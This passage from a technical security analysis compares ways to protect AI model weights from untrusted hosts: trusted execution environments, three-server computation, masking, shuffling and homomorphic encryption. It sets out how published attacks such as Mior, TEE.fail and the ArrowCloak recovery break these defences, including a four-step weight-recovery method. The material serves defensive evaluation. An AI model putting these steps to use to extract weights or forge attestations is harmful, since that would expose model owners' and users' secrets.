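Two attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP, published in November 2026, need no interposer. *Mior* (2026) targets server startup, when a security processor fills in a table of who may use each page of memory. The attacker redirects those writes to a device such as a graphics card, so the real table stays partly blank. The hypervisor can then read and change the protected virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation. The attack worked in all 1,000 attempts on one recent chip, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The attacker has to control both the hypervisor and the BIOS, the software that starts the machine.

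The attack in *SKYFALL* requires only control of privileged software such as the hypervisor. It reads data that a virtual machine leaves in the processor's cache. In one test it recovered a disk-encryption key, and a key that encrypts a model's weights would be a similar target.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access, $50 device, older DDR4 memory | Data protected by SGX and SEV-SNP |
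| WireTap (2025) | Physical access, cheap listening device, DDR4 | Data protected by SGX |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access, control of the kernel, under $1,000, DDR5 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an SEV-SNP machine |
| DDRop (2026) | Brief physical access, control of the host's software, $159 device, DDR5 | Memory of a TDX machine, and forged attestations |
| Mior (2026) | Control of hypervisor and BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card | Memory of an SEV-SNP machine, and forged attestations |
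| Skyfall (2026) | Control of the hypervisor | Processor registers of an SEV-SNP machine, including a key |

AMD treated these two differently from the physical attacks, because SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a hostile hypervisor and BIOS. Its first fixes are dated 12 August, and it scheduled updates to server makers for November and December. A key service should therefore refuse any machine whose attestation report shows outdated firmware, although a forged report could hide that.

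A host can also track which parts of memory a TDX machine uses without breaking the encryption, as Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) did with their tool TDXRay. AMD's *TDXRay* notice classifies such techniques as already known and out of scope for SEV-SNP. Such tracking threatens prompts more than weights. A model without separate experts reads all its layers in the same order for every token, whatever the values of its weights, but the row it reads from the token table depends on the user's text.

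### Which operators to worry about

The memory attacks require physical access to the server and, in most cases, control of its software. At a large cloud company, different people usually have these two kinds of access: technicians replace memory modules, while administrators, who may never enter the building, run the hypervisor. The data centre's guards, cameras and access logs also make it harder to plant a device. An up-to-date TEE is therefore strong protection against one dishonest employee at such a company, and good protection against a remote intruder except in the months between the discovery of a flaw like Mior and its repair.

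But the company as a whole has both kinds of access, and so does a government that can give it orders. De Meulemeester and colleagues list compelled access, insiders and tampering during delivery as realistic ways to plant their device. With a TEE, the owner therefore still has to trust the company not to organise a physical attack on its own servers, but no longer has to trust everyone who works there not to read the servers' memory. It is reasonable to trust Amazon, Google or Microsoft this far, because they would be risking a huge business to steal one model.

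Trusting the operator not to tamper with the hardware is much less reasonable when the operator is a small GPU-rental firm with little business to lose, a member of a network that anyone can join with their own machine, a customer who keeps the server in its own building, or a data centre in a country whose government wants the model. These operators have plenty of time to open a server, and the equipment they need is cheap.

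TEE.fail also creates a risk for owners whose hosts are honest. A thief can buy a server with a genuine Intel processor, extract its attestation key at home and send a forged report to the owner's key service. If the service accepts any genuine Intel chip, the thief then needs only a copy of the encrypted weights, which the owner may have left in ordinary storage because they were encrypted. According to Pogorelec, the Weight Custody Manifest has the same weakness, because a valid signature looks the same whether the chip or a thief made it.

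The remedy is to release keys only to particular machines. Chuang and colleagues suggest keeping a list of approved processors or requiring proof that a machine is in a secure data centre, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for their own machines. This stops an outsider with a stolen key, but not a host whose machines are already approved.

### The two methods compared

| | One host with a TEE | Three-server inference |
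|---|---|---|
| Whom the owner must trust | The chip makers, and the host not to attack its own hardware | Three hosts, no two of which may collude or fall to one attacker |
| What one failure exposes | All the weights, if the TEE or its attestation breaks | No weights if one host is breached, provided the protocol withstands a malicious server |
| What the host sees in normal use | Timing and memory access patterns, while the architecture can stay encrypted | Timing and the full architecture |
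| Speed | 4 to 8% slower on one H100 | 164 seconds per token measured for 7 billion parameters; at least 6 seconds estimated for 70 billion |
| Largest language model run | At least 70 billion parameters, with no limit except the hardware | About 7 billion parameters |
| Maturity | On sale from the main clouds, with new attacks and repairs every year | Research prototypes |

The TEE is far better on speed, size and maturity. Which approach is more secure depends on how often an attacker who already controls the host can also break the TEE. In the earlier illustration, an attacker has a 0.1 chance of breaching each host, and the probability of losing the weights under three-server inference is 0.028. For a single host with a TEE, it is 0.1 × q, where q is the chance that an attacker who has breached the host also breaks the TEE. The single host is therefore safer when q is below 0.28. Adding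 a 0.05 chance of a common cause that breaches all three hosts raises this threshold to 0.077 ÷ 0.145, or about 0.53.

If the attacker is a remote intruder facing a fully updated machine at a large cloud, q is probably well below either threshold, so one TEE protects the weights better than three unprotected servers and costs far less. If the attacker is an operator willing to open its own servers, q may be close to 1. In that case the TEE adds almost nothing, and splitting the weights among three independent operators is much safer.

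### Running each MPC server inside a TEE

An owner can combine the methods by running each of the three servers in its own TEE. A thief then has to control two hosts and break the TEE on both. If q is 0.2 and the breaks are independent, the chance of losing a given server's shares falls from 0.1 to 0.02, and the chance of losing the model falls from 0.028 to about 0.0012.

TEE failures may not be independent, because a flaw in one maker's chips affects every server that uses them. If a 0.2 chance of failure applies to all three TEEs at once, the probability of theft is 0.2 × 0.028, or 0.0056, nearly five times what it would be if they failed independently. Using both Intel and AMD helps, but with three servers and only two major makers, two servers will have chips from the same one. A flaw in those chips would expose two servers, which is enough for a thief, although the thief would still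 have to breach both hosts. Physical attacks are harder to repeat, since someone has to plant an interposer in two buildings that belong to different companies.

Least Authority suggests using the faster semi-honest protocol and relying on TEEs to stop cheating. This works only if the servers also authenticate their messages. Even then it is risky, because DDRop and Mior let an attacker change protected memory as well as read it. An attacker who breaches one TEE this way can cheat, and a semi-honest protocol has no defence against that. An owner who can accept the slower speed should therefore use the slower protocol.

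A valid attestation report must not be enough on its own to obtain shares of the model. If the machine that splits the model sends shares to any server with a valid report, a thief with one extracted attestation key could pose as two servers and collect all the shares. The owner should fix in advance which machine at each host may receive which shares.

None of this reduces the overhead of the computation, because the servers inside the TEEs still work on shares and need as many communication rounds, and the TEEs add their own overhead. Designs that run the hard steps in a small TEE and leave the rest to an untrusted GPU do save time, but their security again depends on the TEE.

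For an owner who has already accepted the overhead of MPC, adding TEEs is an easy decision, because they provide a second layer of protection at every host for a few percent more overhead. An owner who already uses a TEE would have to add two hosts and take on the full overhead of three-server inference, which makes sense only if the owner seriously expects its host to attack the chip.

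## Cheaper ways to mask, split or scramble weights

Three-server inference is slow mainly because the servers must compute softmax, normalisation and activations on numbers that none of them can read. Most of the faster designs give these steps to a small trusted machine, which can read the numbers, and leave the large multiplications to an ordinary GPU that holds disguised weights. The trusted machine can be a TEE or a computer that the model owner runs, so the owner needs only one host.

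A dishonest host can attack disguised weights in two ways. It can observe the model's answers to any number of queries, including queries the host submits itself. It may also have a related public model to work from, since many companies fine-tune open-weight models and fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly. Three-server inference withstands both attacks because a host's shares look random regardless of what else the host knows.

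### Masks that are cheap to remove

In masked outsourcing, the trusted machine adds a secret mask to a weight matrix and gives the sum to the untrusted GPU. The GPU multiplies the input by the masked matrix, and the trusted machine removes the mask's effect from the result. If the mask is a full matrix of random numbers, computing its effect takes as much arithmetic as multiplying by the weights, so the trusted machine saves no work.

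A low-rank mask solves this problem. Suppose the weight matrix has the rows (2, 3) and (3, −1). The trusted machine picks two secret pairs of numbers, (1, 2) and (3, 5), and multiplies each number in the first pair by each number in the second, which gives a mask with the rows (3, 5) and (6, 10). The GPU receives the sums, (5, 8) and (9, 9). For the input (1, 2), it returns 21 and 27. The trusted machine computes 3 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 13, subtracts 13 from the first result and twice 13 from the second, and gets the correct outputs, 8 and 1. With an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, this correction takes about 16,000 multiplications instead of 67 million. Adding up r such masks gives a mask of rank r, which takes r times as much work to remove. The trusted machine can mask the inputs in a similar way.

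*Low-Rank Masking for Single-Server Matrix Multiplication* (Cohen, D'Oliveira and Sprintson, 2026) calculates how much a low-rank mask hides. If the matrix consists of random bits and the mask has rank 10, a host that sees the masked matrix has less than a 50.05 percent chance of guessing any one bit correctly, even with unlimited computing power.

Trained weights are not random bits, however. Cohen and colleagues also show that the host can rule out every matrix whose difference from the masked one has rank greater than r. If only one plausible candidate remains, the host has found the weights. A related public model makes this much easier, because the host then knows roughly what the weights look like.

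Refreshing a low-rank mask weakens the protection. If the host subtracts one masked copy of the weights from another, the weights cancel and leave the difference between the two masks, which reveals the directions they use. With a width of 8,192 and masks of rank 10, there are at most 20 such directions. The host can remove them and read the other 8,172 independent combinations of the matrix's rows unmasked.

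### MOSAIC and noisy equations

MOSAIC, a 2026 system for language models, hides both the weights and the prompts from untrusted GPUs. Its mask combines low-rank factors with random noise, so an attacker has to solve noisy linear equations to find it. Without noise, such equations are easy to solve. For example, 3s + 5t = 31 and 2s + 7t = 39 give s = 2 and t = 5. If small errors change the right-hand sides to 32 and 38, the same calculation gives about s = 3.1 and t = 4.5.

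With ordinary numbers, the host could collect more equations and average out the errors. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) note in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that this version of the problem has an efficient solution. If the numbers wrap around at a modulus, as shares do, averaging fails, and nobody knows an efficient method once there are hundreds of unknowns. Cryptographers call this problem learning with errors (LWE), and many encryption schemes depend on it being hard. MOSAIC also depends on a related problem, learning parity with noise, in which a few equations have errors of any size and the rest have none.

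If both problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, a sound masking scheme of this kind passes both tests. Its masked weights look random even to a host that has a nearly identical public model, and more queries do not help the host. However, some noise remains in the results, so the model's outputs are not exact.

*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) ran MOSAIC's code on Qwen2.5-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, using one trusted and three untrusted H200 GPUs in the same machine. The masked weights took up about 290 gigabytes, twice the size of the originals at two bytes per weight. For each token, the trusted GPU worked for 43 milliseconds and the untrusted ones for 479. MOSAIC took about 0.56 seconds per token, compared with an estimate of at least 6 seconds for three nearby servers running a slightly smaller model. Merbaum and colleagues have a competing system, but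 they tested the faster of MOSAIC's two modes.

In the same tests that gave the 43-millisecond figure, Maverick's untrusted GPU did all the model's weight multiplications in 22 milliseconds, using 8-bit weights. An owner with one trusted H200 could therefore probably answer a single request faster by running the whole model on it without masking. Masking makes more sense if the trusted GPU is too small for the model, or perhaps if it has to serve many requests at once.

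If the trusted GPU is a TEE in the host's building, the weights are also no safer than that TEE. The owner could avoid this by running the trusted GPU in its own building, but the two sides have to exchange messages for every group of multiplications. Maverick needs four exchanges per layer and one at the end, or 321 for a model with 80 layers. At 4 milliseconds per exchange, that is 1.3 seconds of waiting per token, compared with 48 seconds for three-server inference. If MOSAIC needs a similar number of exchanges, this would be practical for an owner that has a few GPUs but not enough to run its model.

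### Checking the GPU's results

MOSAIC does not check the results that the untrusted GPUs return, so a malicious host can alter one and learn from the answer, as in the earlier example with server C.

A simple check would catch this with only two short sums, however large the matrix. Suppose the matrix has rows (2, 3) and (3, −1). The trusted machine secretly picks the numbers 1 and 4. In advance, it adds the first row to four times the second, which gives (14, −1). When the host returns 8 and 1 for the input (1, 2), the trusted machine computes 8 + 4 × 1 = 12 and 14 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 12. If the host had returned 9 instead of 8, the first sum would have been 13 and would not have matched the second.

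Maverick uses a faster version of this check, in which a wrong result has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing. Merbaum and colleagues prove that the check can make other protocols for outsourced multiplication secure against false results, so a future version of MOSAIC might use it. Maverick is designed for open-weight models and hides only the client's text. Merbaum and colleagues describe an extension that also hides the matrix, but the matrix's owner then has to do the preparation privately.

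### Keeping the most valuable part

*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) leaves most of the model readable to the host. It splits a weight matrix into a small part that contains most of the matrix's value and a large part that should be nearly worthless alone. The trusted machine keeps the small part and the host gets the large one.

The split uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple matrices like the mask built from (1, 2) and (3, 5), ordered from strongest to weakest. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, storing the 100 strongest takes about 1.6 million numbers, or 2.4 percent as many as the full matrix. To use the matrix, each side multiplies the input by its own part, and the trusted machine adds the results.

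If the host saw the unmasked inputs of successive layers, it could use them to solve for the missing part, so the trusted machine adds random noise to every input it sends and later subtracts the noise's effect. Refael and colleagues prove that these messages reveal nothing about the missing part to a host that follows the protocol. A later version, SLIP-SEC, adds random checks against a host that returns false results.

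This proof does not cover the value of the weights that the host already has. Refael and colleagues call a split safe if the exposed part lets the host rebuild the model no better than it could by querying the model from outside. They hypothesize that language models have such a split and support this with experiments. When they fine-tuned the exposed part to restore the model, they recovered only some of its performance, and they recovered less when they kept more of the model on the trusted machine.

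A host with a related public model can replace the missing parts more easily, by splitting the public model in the same way and using its strongest parts. If fine-tuning changed those parts only slightly, the combination will probably come close to the secret model. SLIP is therefore better suited to a model that its owner trained from scratch.

### Shuffling the weights

STIP, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, has the model owner put the rows and columns of the weight matrices in a secret order and give the shuffled model to the host. The client receives the order, shuffles each input to match, and unshuffles the output. This works because a weighted sum stays the same when its weights and inputs are reordered in the same way. For example, 2 × 5 + 3 × 4 equals 3 × 4 + 2 × 5. The host needs no trusted machine and can run the model at nearly its normal speed with no loss of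 accuracy.

Like the shuffled copies described earlier, this method is weak because the host still has a working model. The host lacks only the order in which to enter the inputs and read the outputs, which it can get by opening a customer account. The owner can prevent this by having its own gateway do the shuffling, but the host could still work out the order if a related public model exists. Shuffling a column doesn't change which numbers it contains, so the host can sort each column and look for the public column with the most similar values.

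Other systems scale each column of weights by a secret number, shuffle the columns, and keep the secret order in a TEE. This approach, called TEE-shielded partitioning, is meant mainly for models on customers' own devices, where the main processor has a TEE but there is no protected GPU. *Game of Arrows* (Wang et al., 2025) showed that scaling and shuffling do not hide a column's direction. For example, multiplying (1, 2) by 3 gives (3, 6), which points the same way. The paper's attack, ArrowMatch, finds the original order by comparing the directions of the disguised columns with those of the public model's columns.

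### How ArrowCloak failed

Wang and co-authors then proposed ArrowCloak, which also changes the columns' directions. It scales each column, adds a different multiple of one secret vector to it, and shuffles the columns. The TEE can correct the GPU's outputs with little computation because the mask has rank one.

In August 2026, Liu and colleagues published an attack on ArrowCloak that needs only the disguised weights and the public model the owner started from, with no queries. The attack works because every column's mask points in the same direction.

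Suppose two secret columns are (4, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 5), and the secret vector is (0, 0, 1). ArrowCloak might double the first column and add 50 times the vector, giving (8, 2, 54). It might then triple the second column and subtract 80 times the vector, giving (3, 9, −65), and swap the two columns. The last number in each column is now meaningless, but the first two keep their original proportions, since 8 to 2 is the same as 4 to 1 and 3 to 9 is the same as 1 to 3. The attacker can match the columns to those of the public model by comparing only the first two numbers.

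A real secret vector affects every number in the column, so the attacker cannot simply ignore one of them. But the added multiples are so large that the vector's direction dominates the whole matrix, and singular value decomposition finds it immediately. The attack has four steps:

1. Find the dominant direction in the disguised weights.
2. Remove that direction from both the disguised and the public weights.
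3. Match each disguised column to the public column with the most similar remaining direction.
4. Estimate each column's scale and mask from the public column, and undo them.

The attacker has to rely on the public model's values in the removed direction, but the recovered columns keep the changes from the owner's private fine-tuning in every other direction.

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on six combinations of models and tasks, covering text, image classification, image segmentation and image generation. It matched 99.92 to 100 percent of the columns. The recovered classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94 to 99.5 percent of inputs. The attack on BERT-base took less than 12 seconds. All the models were small by current standards, but larger ones probably would not be safer, because the mathematics suggests that wider matrices make the mask's direction easier to find.

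The obvious repair is to use more secret vectors. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-base, whose columns mostly have 768 numbers.

| Secret vectors | TEE's work, compared with doing every multiplication itself | Same answers as the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 95.5% |
| 128 | 25% | 90.0% |
| 256 | 50% | 74.4% |
| 512 | 100% | 48.1% |

The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, so 48 percent accuracy is no better than guessing. The fix stops the attacker only when the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU.

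ArrowCloak's designers also argued that recovering the weights was as hard as solving LWE. To prove this, they would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. They showed only that ArrowCloak's equations can be written in a form that resembles LWE. Liu and colleagues add that the equations lack the random, independent numbers that make LWE hard. The MOSAIC paper had already criticised the argument in July 2026. An owner who hears that a scheme "rests on LWE" should ask a cryptographer to check whether its designers have proved that breaking it would mean solving LWE, or only that its equations resemble LWE.

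### Noise from a small stock

ArrowCloak failed because a related model was public. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) shows that queries alone can break a design like TransLinkGuard, another TEE-based shuffling system.

In TransLinkGuard, the GPU computes some intermediate values in their normal order and sends them to the TEE. The TEE adds noise, shuffles the values into the secret order and returns them for the next multiplication. It then has to subtract the noise's effect from the result. Computing that effect for fresh noise would require the TEE to multiply by the whole weight matrix, which the design is meant to avoid. Practical versions therefore prepare a small stock of noise vectors and their effects in advance, and combine them in new random proportions for each query.

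The combinations are less random than they look. Suppose the intermediate values are (5, 2, 9) and the stock contains one noise vector, (1, 3, 4). Adding it twice gives (7, 8, 17), and adding it five times gives (10, 17, 29). An attacker who sends the same prompt both times can subtract the results to get (3, 9, 12), which shows the noise's direction. The attacker can then cancel the noise by taking three times the first value minus the second, which gives 13 in both cases, the same as without noise.

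A larger stock of vectors only means that the attacker needs more queries. Once attackers can cancel the noise, they can find the secret order by comparing the shuffled values with the unshuffled ones that the GPU computed earlier. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes, and found that the attack also works at the scale of 405-billion-parameter models.

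The attack paper lists SLIP among the systems that mask, outsource and restore values in this way, but its attack does not show that SLIP is broken. SLIP is safe from the attack if the trusted machine uses new noise every time. The owner then has to compute the effect of that noise for every token, which takes as much arithmetic as the host's multiplications. The owner can do this in advance, like a dealer in MPC, but this does not reduce the total work.

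### Rearranging weights in GPU memory

CloakLM, by Jain, Go and Mahajan, is designed to protect weights from a thief who copies the GPU's memory. It rearranges the weights in that memory so that the copy is useless to someone who does not know the layout. The weights keep their values, and the GPU can still use its ordinary arithmetic.

Scrambling the layout of weights in memory is a sensible extra barrier against an intruder who gets a brief look at the memory. It is much weaker against the host, because the program that runs the model has to find each weight, and anyone who can watch that program for long enough can work out the layout. Changing the layout regularly makes old knowledge of it useless, but a thief with a related public model could still match blocks of weights by their values.

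| Design | Who holds the secret | A host that watches many queries | A host with a related public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSAIC | Trusted GPU | Safe if the noisy equations are hard, but nobody checks results | Safe on the same condition |
| SLIP | Trusted machine | Safe with new noise for every query | Can probably fill in the missing part |
| STIP | Client | Gets a working model if it is also a client | Can probably match the columns |
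| TransLinkGuard with a stock of noise | TEE | Recovers the secret order | Doesn't need one |
| ArrowCloak | TEE | Doesn't need queries | Recovers the weights |
| CloakLM | Software that runs the model | Can work out the layout if it watches that software | Can probably match the blocks |

Only MOSAIC passes both tests, but it is by far the slowest of these designs. The others either disguise millions of weights with a few thousand secret numbers or leave most weights readable, and none relies on a hard mathematical problem that would make up for this weakness. They offer a fine-tuned open-weight model little protection from a determined host.

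### Homomorphic encryption on one host

With homomorphic encryption, the owner could encrypt the weights, give them to a single host and keep the key. The host would compute the answer in encrypted form without a TEE or a second operator, and the owner would decrypt it.

A toy version shows how a host can add numbers it cannot read. Let the secret key be 7, with all arithmetic modulo 1,000. To encrypt 2, the owner picks a random number, 31, and computes 31 × 7 + 200 + 3 = 420, where the 200 stands for 2 and the 3 is noise. The host receives 31 and 420. To encrypt 3, the owner picks 58, computes 58 × 7 + 300 − 2 = 704, and sends the host 58 and 704. The host adds the pairs to get 89 and 1,124, which is 124 modulo 1,000. The owner computes 124 − 89 × 7, which is 501 modulo 1,000, and rounds it to 500, which stands for 5.

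Real schemes use much longer keys, and their security depends on versions of LWE. The noise grows with every operation, much faster for multiplication than for addition. A long computation, such as running a language model, therefore needs a compute-intensive step that resets the noise.

Shokri and Tsoutsos (2026) explain in *Terrazzo* that CKKS, the main scheme for encrypted inference, has no direct way to multiply matrices, so these multiplications take up most of the running time. A newer scheme, GL, can multiply matrices directly, but its encrypted data and keys are so large that a simple GPU version would need terabytes of memory even for small language models. Terrazzo is designed to reduce that memory use.

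*MOAI* reports an average of 2.36 minutes per input for BERT-base on one GPU, less than half the time of an earlier system. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters, so if the time grew in proportion to size, a model with 70 billion parameters would take about 25 hours per input. Zhou and colleagues note that most tests of cryptographic inference stop at about the size of BERT. Among the larger tests, one ran Llama-2-7B on eight consumer GPUs but encrypted only the last 128 of up to 4,096 input tokens.

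These systems encrypt the client's prompt but let the host read the weights. Hiding the weights takes more computation. The host can multiply encrypted weights by a readable prompt in the first layer, but the results are encrypted, so every later layer has to multiply encrypted numbers by encrypted numbers. A model owner who wants to hide the weights would therefore get slower inference than the published speeds suggest.

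Encrypted weights look random to the host, however many queries it watches and whatever public models it has, but decryption can expose them. A malicious host could open a customer account, send a prompt and give the owner a block of encrypted weights in place of the answer. If the owner decrypted the block and returned it to the customer account, the host would have those weights in readable form. Returning only the chosen token would reduce the leak to a few bits per query. To stop it completely, the owner would need proof that the host ran the right computation. Generating such proofs can take orders of magnitude more work than the computation itself, according to Merbaum and colleagues.
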